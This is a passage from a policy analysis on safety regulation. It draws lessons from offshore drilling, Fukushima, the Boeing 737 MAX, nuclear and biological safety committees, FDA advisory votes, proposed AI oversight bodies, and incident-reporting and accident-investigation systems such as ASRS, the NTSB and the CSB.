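Within weeks the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, announced he would split the agency in three. By late 2011, one bureau leased the seabed, another enforced safety, and a third office collected the money. The commissioners called the plan a significant improvement but did not think it would protect safety staff from pressure to raise production. They wanted Congress to create an independent safety agency inside the department, led by a technically trained director with a fixed term of five or six years. The government had already separated safety from resource development in mining by creating the Mine Safety and Health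 Administration, as the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, noted in its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016). Congress did not pass a law creating an independent safety agency for offshore drilling.

The split therefore rested on a secretary's orders, and a later secretary could undo much of it the same way. In July 2026 Doug Burgum signed an order recombining leasing and safety in a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). The new agency differs from the old MMS because revenue collection stays separate (Mondaq, *Coming Full Circle*, 2026). The department promises to keep every safety rule. The offshore industry's association argues that having two agencies apply the same law causes delays and inconsistent decisions (Rigzone, *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*).

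Senior lawmakers think the merger could weaken oversight and have asked for an investigation (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). In August the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced that he was leaving for Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Halliburton had supplied the cement for the well that blew out in 2010. People who write about regulatory capture worry about such moves, though this one doesn't prove that he favoured the company. It is too early to know whether the merger will affect accidents.

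The commission also recommended an industry safety institute and cited nuclear operators as one of its models. It insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby, but in 2011 the companies set up a Center for Offshore Safety within that lobby.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which oversaw the plant, belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission of ten, including scientists, doctors, lawyers and a local resident. The commission held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

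The commission found that NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it but gave no specific order. In the early 1990s, a separate government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, and had asked the utilities to help write the explanation of why they did not need to.

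The Diet's commission called the relationship between NISA and TEPCO regulatory capture. It described long-standing collusion and concluded that the accident "could and should have been avoided", in the words of Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators*. TEPCO also knew far more about its reactors than NISA did, so even an honest official would have struggled to contradict the company.

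In September 2012 the government replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has five commissioners and is attached to the environment ministry. The law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority also applies new standards to old reactors. In 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because the owner could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. A drawback of this independence is that many reactors stood idle for years awaiting approval, while utilities burned more gas and coal.

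### Boeing staff acting for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered a program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS moved the tail without a pilot's approval, which made it a simple kind of autonomous system.

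The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees American aircraft makers, but it relies on delegated certification, in which some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than the FAA's engineers do, and using them saves the government money, but the manufacturer pays them and controls their careers.

The US House Transportation Committee spent 18 months investigating the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Its staff blamed Boeing's mistaken assumptions and lack of openness, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Only the Democratic majority's staff wrote the report. Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing,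 FAA Missteps, House Says*.

The most serious evidence about delegation concerned a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation. The pilot judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react within about four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but none of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of such employees said they had perceived undue pressure.

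The FAA had another warning between the crashes, in December 2018, when its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Because that estimate covered decades, it implied a small risk during the few months Boeing expected to need for new software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came three months later.

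Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer appoints to act on the FAA's behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check the assumptions behind new safety-critical features, including how pilots will react, before delegating approval of those features.

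The Act did not end the conflict of interest. In 2024 an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing could still retaliate against these employees through their pay and ranking for layoffs. A month before that finding, a piece of the fuselage had blown off a nearly new MAX in flight because Boeing workers had left out four bolts. Federal investigators partly blamed the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct repeated production faults.

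The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) found production quality comparable in both sets of weeks and returned the whole task to Boeing from 20 July 2026. This was a fairer comparison than most regulators attempt, because both sides certified aircraft from the same production lines, but Boeing knew which weeks were the FAA's. These certificates also confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate, so the comparison does not show whether Boeing's staff can safely approve a design, which is where delegation failed with MCAS.

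The FAA now does more of the design review itself. When it approved the smaller MAX 7 in August, the FAA (2026) said it had "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, pilot warnings and other safety-critical areas. It cleared the largest version, the MAX 10, in October, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

### Recurring faults, and the cases nobody investigates

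Britain's energy department, the MMS and the Japanese ministry each promoted the industry they policed. Congress had already formally removed that conflict at the NRC in 1974 and at the FAA in 1996, yet both agencies still trusted the companies too much. Separating the two roles therefore seems worthwhile but not enough.

Dependence on the operator's expertise is harder to fix. A utility chose which valves mattered, Japanese utilities helped justify a gap in the rules that applied to them, and Boeing's employees decided what to tell the FAA about a simulator test. Safety cases carry the same risk because the operator writes them. A regulator can reduce this dependence by hiring engineers who can challenge the operator, which is why the National Commission wanted offshore inspectors and engineers to be on salary scales like the NRC's.

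Most of these disasters also followed a written warning. More inspections or incident reports would have helped little if nobody had to act on them. But hindsight makes a warning look clearer than it was. The NRC collected an enormous amount of information from its plants, and investigators picked out the reports that described the coming accident. They had less reason to count the equally worrying reports that were not followed by an accident.

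Inquiries also study only failures, so they cannot show how often similar arrangements succeeded. Three of these five overseers both promoted and policed their industries. If three in five of all comparable regulators did the same, this sample would give no sign that the combination is dangerous.

The successes that accident inquiries leave out can be important. The FAA used delegated certification throughout the 16 years before the mid-air collision over Washington in January 2025, and in that time no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person. In Japan, NISA oversaw the Onagawa nuclear plant as well as Fukushima Daiichi. Onagawa was closer to the 2011 earthquake, but its owner had built it on higher ground, and all three reactors shut down safely.

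## What standing safety committees have achieved

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards can advise the NRC but cannot refuse a licence, so the NRC could license the Three Mile Island reactor while the committee's question was still open. Most safety committees also can only advise, so what they achieve depends on whether the people who make the decisions have to listen.

### How the reactor committee became independent

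The committee began as an internal panel of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor. In 1955 it wrote to the AEC about the Fermi plant, a fast reactor planned for a site near Detroit, because of the design's "novel character", according to ACRS's *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962). In a June 1956 letter, it advised that nobody yet had enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC kept the letter private and issued a construction permit two months later.

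Members of Congress were angry when they found out. In 1957 they wrote the committee into law and required it to report publicly on every application to build or run a nuclear power plant. They did not give it a veto, and the Fermi reactor went ahead. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant flow and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

The U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation* limits the committee to 15 members, whom the NRC appoints for four-year terms. They work part-time and specialise in subjects such as fuel, earthquakes and operator error. The NRC's *A compilation of reports of the Advisory Committee on reactor safeguards* contains 47 reports from 1996 alone, all public.

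### Emergency cooling

The best example of the committee changing reactor requirements comes from the 1960s, when utilities began ordering much larger reactors. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the fuel could melt, and in a large reactor it might burn through the containment building that engineers had counted on to hold it.

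In November 1965 the committee's chairman, W. D. Manly, wrote to the AEC about a related danger, a rupture of the reactor vessel. He considered this very unlikely, but wrote that protection against it would become "desirable, even prudent" as reactors grew in number and size and moved closer to cities. In August 1966 the ACRS said that the emergency cooling system at Indian Point 2, a plant near New York City, needed a greater flow of water. In its letter on the Dresden 3 reactor in Illinois, the ACRS (1966) judged that emergency cooling would probably prevent a meltdown, but noted that the systems might fail together. It therefore wanted the owner to make a broken pipe less likely, beginning with a thorough review of how the whole primary system was designed and made.

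The committee had also drafted a general letter recommending that future large reactors be able to cope with melted fuel. The AEC persuaded it to hold the letter back and instead set up a task force on emergency cooling. In October the ACRS (1966) publicly called for research on how molten fuel behaves and for designs that could survive a cooling system failure. The task force reported in 1967 that containment might not hold if emergency cooling failed, so preventing a meltdown became the main safeguard. After small-scale cooling tests went badly in Idaho, the AEC issued interim standards in 1971 and binding ones at the end of 1973.

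The failed tests also forced the AEC to act, but the committee had raised the problem years earlier, and the AEC had reason to fear a public letter from a body whose review the law required. The committee's success also led engineers and regulators to concentrate on large broken pipes and pay less attention to small leaks, such as the one through the stuck valve at Three Mile Island.

### Gaining and losing the right to an answer

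After Three Mile Island, the President's Commission recommended that the committee no longer have to review every licence application, but be able to initiate rulemaking and demand a formal response from the NRC. In its reply, which the NRC published, the committee proposed only that the agency answer its recommendations on the public record within a reasonable time, such as 30 days.

The resulting rule, the NRC's *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, gave the agency 90 days to respond whenever the committee recommended a new rule. If the agency declined or delayed, it had to give reasons, and it had to publish both the recommendation and its response. The NRC didn't have to agree, but the rule made it harder to dismiss a warning without explanation.

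In May 2025, President Trump's executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* required the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. The committee began to comply the next month. According to the NRC's *ACRS Full Committee and Subcommittee Structure* (2026), nine members were sharing the reviews of 14 new reactor projects in January 2026. The NRC had referred only two issues at existing plants to them, the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan and some unusual power increases. When the NRC proposed to rewrite its licensing rules, the committee limited its review to five topics.

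The NRC published a rule on 17 November 2026 to make the narrower role permanent. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that it would:

- end the automatic referral of licence renewals to the committee
- end its regular review of the NRC's safety research
- remove its authority to recommend a new rule and receive a response within 90 days
- exclude subjects such as physical security and emergency planning beyond the site
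- set a minimum of seven members, where the law had set only a maximum.

As of early December, the rule was due to take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC received significant objections by 17 December. The House has passed a bill that goes further, but the Senate has not voted on it. Under the bill, the committee would review a licence application only if the NRC decided that it should, although *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from Rep. Harshbarger's office, says the committee could still identify important safety issues itself.

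Calls to narrow the reviews predate the executive order. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), which supports advanced reactors, wanted the committee to focus on novel, safety-significant issues and merge duplicate meetings. The current chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule, and Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes him as saying it reflects the committee's mission. Nine part-time experts can't examine everything, and reviewing familiar designs leaves them less time for unfamiliar ones.

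But the President's Commission wanted fewer compulsory reviews in exchange for stronger powers, and the 2026 rule removes some of the reviews and some of the powers. Novelty is also a poor guide to danger. The reactor at Three Mile Island was a conventional design, and the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse came from corrosion in an ageing plant, a problem that a licence renewal review might consider. The NRC expects to save about $390,000 a year at most, which is very little for an agency that spends more than $900 million, so faster licensing has to justify the change. In September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the NRC, among other things, what part the safety committee had played in 27 new rulemakings.

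### Committees for biological research

In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, then created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Its first guidelines, issued in 1976, prohibited the experiments that seemed most dangerous and set containment levels for the rest. As evidence grew that most of the work was safer than biologists had feared, the committee helped relax the rules. A standing committee can do this more easily than a legislature, because a legislature may never revisit a law it passed out of alarm.

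The committee later reviewed gene therapy trials in public, and until 1997 NIH-funded institutions needed approval from both the committee and the NIH director to begin one. The NIH then left approval to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, and the committee could only advise. A death in 1999 showed that its advice could be lost between the two agencies. Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania after researchers injected a modified virus into an artery leading to his liver. Sheryl Gay Stolberg reported in The New York Times that the committee had objected to this route and the researchers had agreed to use a vein, but that the FDA later had them change back without the committee's knowledge. It is not known whether using the vein would have saved him. In 2019 the NIH ended the committee's reviews of individual trials, calling them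 duplicative, and gave it a new name and a broader remit to discuss emerging technologies.

Universities and companies that receive NIH money for this research must also have a local biosafety committee. It needs at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, and researchers cannot begin many kinds of experiment without its approval. This formal power to block work is stronger than any the reactor committee has had.

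Some of these committees barely functioned. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of them for their minutes, which the NIH required them to release on request. The group reported in *Mandate for Failure* that some had not met for years and that others refused to share their minutes or blacked out most of the text. The group had an agenda, and a committee that ignored its request may still have done its job. But the group's later records requests revealed that Texas A&M University had not reported a worker's 2006 infection with *Brucella* bacteria. Federal officials suspended the university's research on dangerous pathogens, and the university paid a $1 million fine.

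Since June 2025 the NIH has required institutions to post the minutes of their biosafety committee meetings online. Anyone can now check whether a committee meets, although publishing the minutes will not make a weak committee competent. The NIH has also begun a wider overhaul of its biosafety rules.

### How often the drug regulator disagrees

The FDA asks committees of outside experts to vote in public on difficult decisions about medicines and medical devices. These votes provide a better statistical record than exists for any other committee here. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA disagreed with the committee's recommendation 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee, for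 example by refusing a product the committee had supported. It disagreed more often when the committee was divided.

Agreement in the other 78% of decisions does not show that the committees determined them, because the FDA's staff might have reached most of them anyway. A committee that always told the agency what it wanted to hear would score 100% on this measure. A better test would compare what the staff thought before the meeting with what the agency did afterwards.

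An agency can face consequences for overruling a committee that votes in public. In November 2020, no member of an FDA committee supported the main evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The agency approved it the following June, three members resigned, and Congress investigated. The maker stopped selling the drug in 2024. The committee did not prevent the approval, but doctors and insurers knew about its doubts when they decided whether to use or pay for the drug.

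### AI committees in law and in companies

California has considered two public committees for AI. One was the Board of Frontier Models, which SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, would have created "to oversee the development" of the most powerful models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The governor and the legislature would have chosen its nine members, and the board would have approved regulations on which models the law covered and how to audit them. The attorney general would have had to go to court to stop a release, because the board could not have done so itself.

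The state's later bill on AI auditing, SB 813, proposed a weaker body in the version before the Assembly in July 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a commission of seven members, five of them chosen by the governor, including two from AI businesses. The commission would have written and published standards for auditors and reviewed them every year. A company would not have been liable just for failing to meet a standard, so the commission's influence would have depended on customers, auditors and courts taking the standards seriously.

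AI companies have also created safety committees, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 provides for one on each company's board. Since September 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has had the authority to delay a model's release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made sure it kept this authority when the company restructured in 2025. That year Kolter declined to tell AP whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing confidentiality. OpenAI postponed a freely downloadable model in July 2025 for more safety tests, but its chief executive announced the delay without attributing it to the committee.

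An earlier safety board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft, failed at least once. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a GPT-4 version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras, offers a clearer case of a company committee affecting a dangerous product. In 2022 its outside ethics board voted eight to four against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, the chief executive announced plans for such drones anyway. Within days nine members had used their most effective power, which was to resign and explain why in public, and he had paused the project.

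### Who appoints, who answers and who can say no

| Committee | Who appoints it | Is its advice public? | Must anyone answer it? | Can it stop work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safeguards | The NRC | Yes | The NRC, within 90 days, but only on proposals for new rules; due to end in 2027 | No, but new plants need its report |
| Recombinant DNA, before 1997 | The NIH and its parent department | Yes | The NIH director, who made the final decision | Jointly with the director |
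| Local biosafety | The institution it oversees | Minutes on request, and online since 2025 | Researchers must obey it | Yes |
| Drug advisory | The FDA | Yes, with votes | The FDA must record its reasons | No |
| Board of Frontier Models (vetoed) | Governor and legislature | It would have approved public regulations | Developers would have had to follow the regulations | No |
| SB 813 commission (July 2026 draft) | Mostly the governor | Yes, as standards | No | No |
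| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI's directors | No | Managers must obey it | Yes |

The local biosafety committees and OpenAI's committee have the clearest power to stop work, but the organisations they oversee choose their members. Both have worked mostly in private. The reactor and drug committees have no veto, but their influence is better documented, as in the case of emergency cooling for reactors.

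This could be partly an illusion, because only public committees leave a record that outsiders can study. OpenAI's committee could have delayed five releases or none, and the public evidence might look the same. Still, the Fermi and Gelsinger cases suggest that private advice is easy to override, and the weak biosafety committees suggest that a veto has little effect if nobody checks whether the committee meets. A legislature could require an AI company's committee to publish the date of each decision, the result and any dissent. This would show whether the committee had ever refused approval, while revealing little about the model.

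## What incident-reporting systems catch and miss

Committees and inspectors depend on the people who work with the machinery every day to report near misses. American aviation has the most admired system for collecting these reports. It exists because one airline's crew died making a mistake that another airline's crew had survived six weeks earlier.

### How a pilot's report travels

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early towards Dulles airport in Virginia and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. In October a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place and just missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning other pilots.

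The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975, but pilots had an obvious reason not to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over in April 1976 because it understands aviation and has no power to punish a pilot. The FAA still pays for the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

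1. A pilot, controller, flight attendant, mechanic or anyone else involved files a report online or by post.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how urgent it is. The analysts are themselves experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics.
3. If the report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it.
4. Analysts combine reports of the same event, and may phone the reporter with questions.
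5. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter, and returns the strip of the form that carries the name.
6. Analysts add selected reports to a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

The returned strip is the reporter's proof of filing, which may be needed if the FAA learns of a violation from another source. The FAA can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold: the violation was inadvertent; it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified; the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years; and the pilot sent the report within 10 days. Kaplow and Shavell's theory supports this kind of safe harbour, which here covers only honest mistakes.

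NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and has received over 2.3 million in all. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846. Airline and air-taxi pilots filed more than half of those, and controllers and mechanics about 3% each. NASA sent 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports. Many alerts concern small problems. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a piece of closed pavement for a taxiway. The reports have also influenced national rules, including the 1981 ban on unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical stages of a flight.

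NASA doesn't check whether reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) are true, as its *ASRS Database Online* warns, and it cannot order anyone to act on them. It also admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) calls the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting, but also describes a copy that did badly. The Federal Railroad Administration set it up for railway workers, with NASA running it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Having a neutral body receive the reports is evidently not enough if employers see no benefit in taking part.

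### When the law requires a report

Nuclear plants have much less choice about what to report. A plant's owner must notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many lesser events, such as an unplanned reactor shutdown. A written report on the cause and the repairs must follow within 60 days. The report names the plant, the NRC publishes it, and inspectors can use it as evidence of a violation. Resident inspectors also read the plant's internal fault reports, so an owner who doesn't report an event runs a real risk of discovery. Outsiders can't easily estimate how many events go unreported, because the plants keep the fuller records.

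Even a complete report is useless if nobody studies it, as the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse showed. The NRC opened an office in 1979 to analyse such reports, and moved the work to other departments 20 years later.

Reporting systems can miss most problems even when the law requires reports, as medical devices show. Manufacturers must normally tell the FDA within 30 days if they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. Hospitals have a narrower duty, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. But a manufacturer knows only what hospitals and patients tell it. In 1986 the GAO, which audits for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that serious problems were less likely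 to reach it than minor ones. Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals in 1990.

Surgeons began using power morcellators, which cut tissue into pieces small enough to remove through a tiny incision, in the early 1990s. If a patient had an undetected cancer, the blades could spread it. According to a later GAO inquiry, the FDA received no report of this until December 2013. The devices had worked as designed, so a doctor who saw the cancer return had little reason to see it as a device failure. An autonomous system that causes harm while doing exactly what its maker intended could escape a reporting duty in the same way.

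At the other extreme, a study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the FAA. A bird strike leaves evidence, several people usually know about it, and nobody is to blame. Few incidents with an AI agent or an industrial robot would be as easy to admit.

Compulsion seems to produce more reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for the Washington research centre CSET, compares two systems that covered hospitals in New York State. The state's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. A national voluntary system run by a body that accredits hospitals collected 176 from New York in roughly the same period. This comparison exaggerates the effect of compulsion, because the voluntary system covered only cases of death, permanent harm or severe temporary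 harm, while the state's system also included milder complications. Dixon and Frase also say the state's data led to new procedures that cut operations on the wrong patient or body part from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but a change that small could easily be chance.

Computer security provides better evidence. In a 2023 study that Wei and Heim describe, Kesari found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. If companies took more care because they would have to report breaches, the requirement was useful even before anyone read the reports.

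### Investigators who cannot punish

Staff are wary of an investigator who can fine their employer, so the United States has two boards that investigate accidents but cannot fine anyone, write rules or order repairs.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the older of the two, investigates every air crash. It invites the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to contribute experts and data, and research cited by Wei and Heim suggests that companies cooperate more readily because the board has no regulatory power. American law also bars plaintiffs from using the board's report as evidence in suits for damages. Because the board is separate from the FAA, it can criticise the agency, which the FAA's own investigators would find awkward. The transport department must answer each of the board's recommendations within 90 days, but may reject them.

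In 1990 Congress created the Chemical Safety Board on the same model. It has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million a year. In WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026), a former workplace-safety official says regulators look mainly for broken rules, while the board can examine causes no rule covers, such as tired workers or postponed maintenance.

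A safety board and the state's labour department both investigated after a 900,000-gallon tank of caustic liquid collapsed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, on 26 May 2026, killing 11 workers. The board reported in August that contractors had warned the company at least three times in ten months that the tank's walls had become dangerously thin. In November the department announced fines of more than $10 million and alleged 75 safety violations, according to KNKX's *Longview paper mill slapped with $10M in state fines* (2026). The company says the state left out important facts, and plans to appeal. The contractors' warnings had gone to managers, who decided when to repair the tank. A rule requiring companies to report only accidents would not have brought those warnings to an inspector.

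Companies can also easily ignore an investigator that has no enforcement powers. Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion* describes a company in Columbus where a 2021 explosion killed one employee. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) sent the company five recommendations in 2023 and says it never got a proper answer. On 1 September 2026 the company pleaded guilty to federal criminal charges over the explosion. The board wrote again nine days later, and the company still did not reply.

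The White House has repeatedly tried to close the board, arguing that it duplicates the work of other agencies. Congress rejected the proposal for 2026 and gave the board $14 million in a bill that President Trump signed in January, according to IHMM's *Chemical Safety Board Funding* (2026). In April he again asked for no funding, for 2027, the sixth such attempt since 2017 according to Safety+Health (2026). A House subcommittee proposed $8.2 million. The full committee restored the $14 million after the Longview disaster, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026), but both chambers still had to agree on the amount. By August each had passed a stopgap bill to keep agencies running into December if the full budget was late.

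### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following Route 4, which passed close beneath the approach to one of the runways.

There was already plenty of evidence of the danger. KBIA (2025) reports that the NTSB counted 15,214 cases between October 2021 and December 2024 in which an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The airport had 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in that period. In 85 of the cases, about one every two weeks, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

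People had also noticed the problem without statistics. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, a working group of air traffic staff recommended moving or removing Route 4 after a pilot broke off a landing to avoid a helicopter 200 feet away. The FAA did neither. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review the data it had and to act on such recommendations as part of the probable cause. The board also blames the air traffic system for relying too much on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the helicopter crew for failing to see and avoid the plane.

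The 85 encounters formed a pattern that anyone analysing the flight data could have found beforehand, so it is harder here than in most inquiries to argue that the problem was clear only in hindsight. The FAA would have needed the same figures for other airports to know how unusual the pattern was. The board has asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such encounters. It has also asked the Army to find out what discourages its helicopter pilots from filing safety reports.

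The FAA closed the relevant stretch of Route 4 after the crash, and controllers there are no longer allowed to rely on pilots' eyesight alone to keep aircraft apart. But six months after the NTSB made its 50 recommendations, its chairwoman complained that many serious gaps were no closer to being fixed (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

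Congress has argued mostly about ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The board has recommended it since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 for a Senate bill requiring it, one vote short of the two-thirds needed under a fast-track procedure. Opponents feared that the bill's rules on broadcasting a position would expose military aircraft to enemies. The House passed its own, looser bill. On 17 November negotiators announced that they had agreed to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft, but they had not yet agreed on what the military must do, according to The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz expected a final vote before the end of the year. Without one, the next Congress will have to start again.

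### Why report counts mislead

Because the board also counted flights, the 15,214 close encounters at Washington can be turned into a rate of about one for every 62 take-offs and landings. Most reporting systems have no such count. Reports to ASRS fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet rather than because flying became safer.

By 2023 the ASRS total was back to 106,087, and NASA called the surge a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. In 2025, monthly reports to a programme run by ACSF, a safety foundation for charter airlines, fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. In its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), ACSF suggests that safety may have improved, but concedes that people may simply have been reporting less. Report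 totals cannot reveal worsening safety if both rises and falls are interpreted as good signs.

Researchers need a second source to tell whether a rise in reports reflects more incidents or better reporting. For example, if radar shows that close encounters between aircraft stayed constant while pilots' reports of them doubled, reporting improved. Researchers can also estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose hospital staff report 100 incidents, patients report 50, and 25 are on both lists. The staff caught half of the incidents that patients reported, so if they caught the same share of all incidents, about 200 occurred. The estimate is too low if both groups tend to notice the same incidents.

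A change in reporting rules can affect the number of recorded incidents more than any change in safety does. Dixon and Frase note that the US road-safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. After the regulator made reporting compulsory in 2021, it recorded 522 crashes of vehicles with various levels of automation in under two years. Cars with these systems also became more common, but the first figure is for investigations and the second is for reports, so the increase is very weak evidence of how dangerous the cars were.

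Safety managers have also debated for decades whether small accidents predict large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurer, estimated that for each serious injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many companies inferred that preventing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion. Wei and Heim cite research indicating that fewer near misses can mean fewer harmful events. They also cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. That study shows that near misses are common, but not that their ratio to serious accidents is fixed.

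The usual counterexample is BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel found that BP had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe. The United crew's near miss in 1974, by contrast, was a good predictor of the TWA crash because the same misunderstanding caused both.

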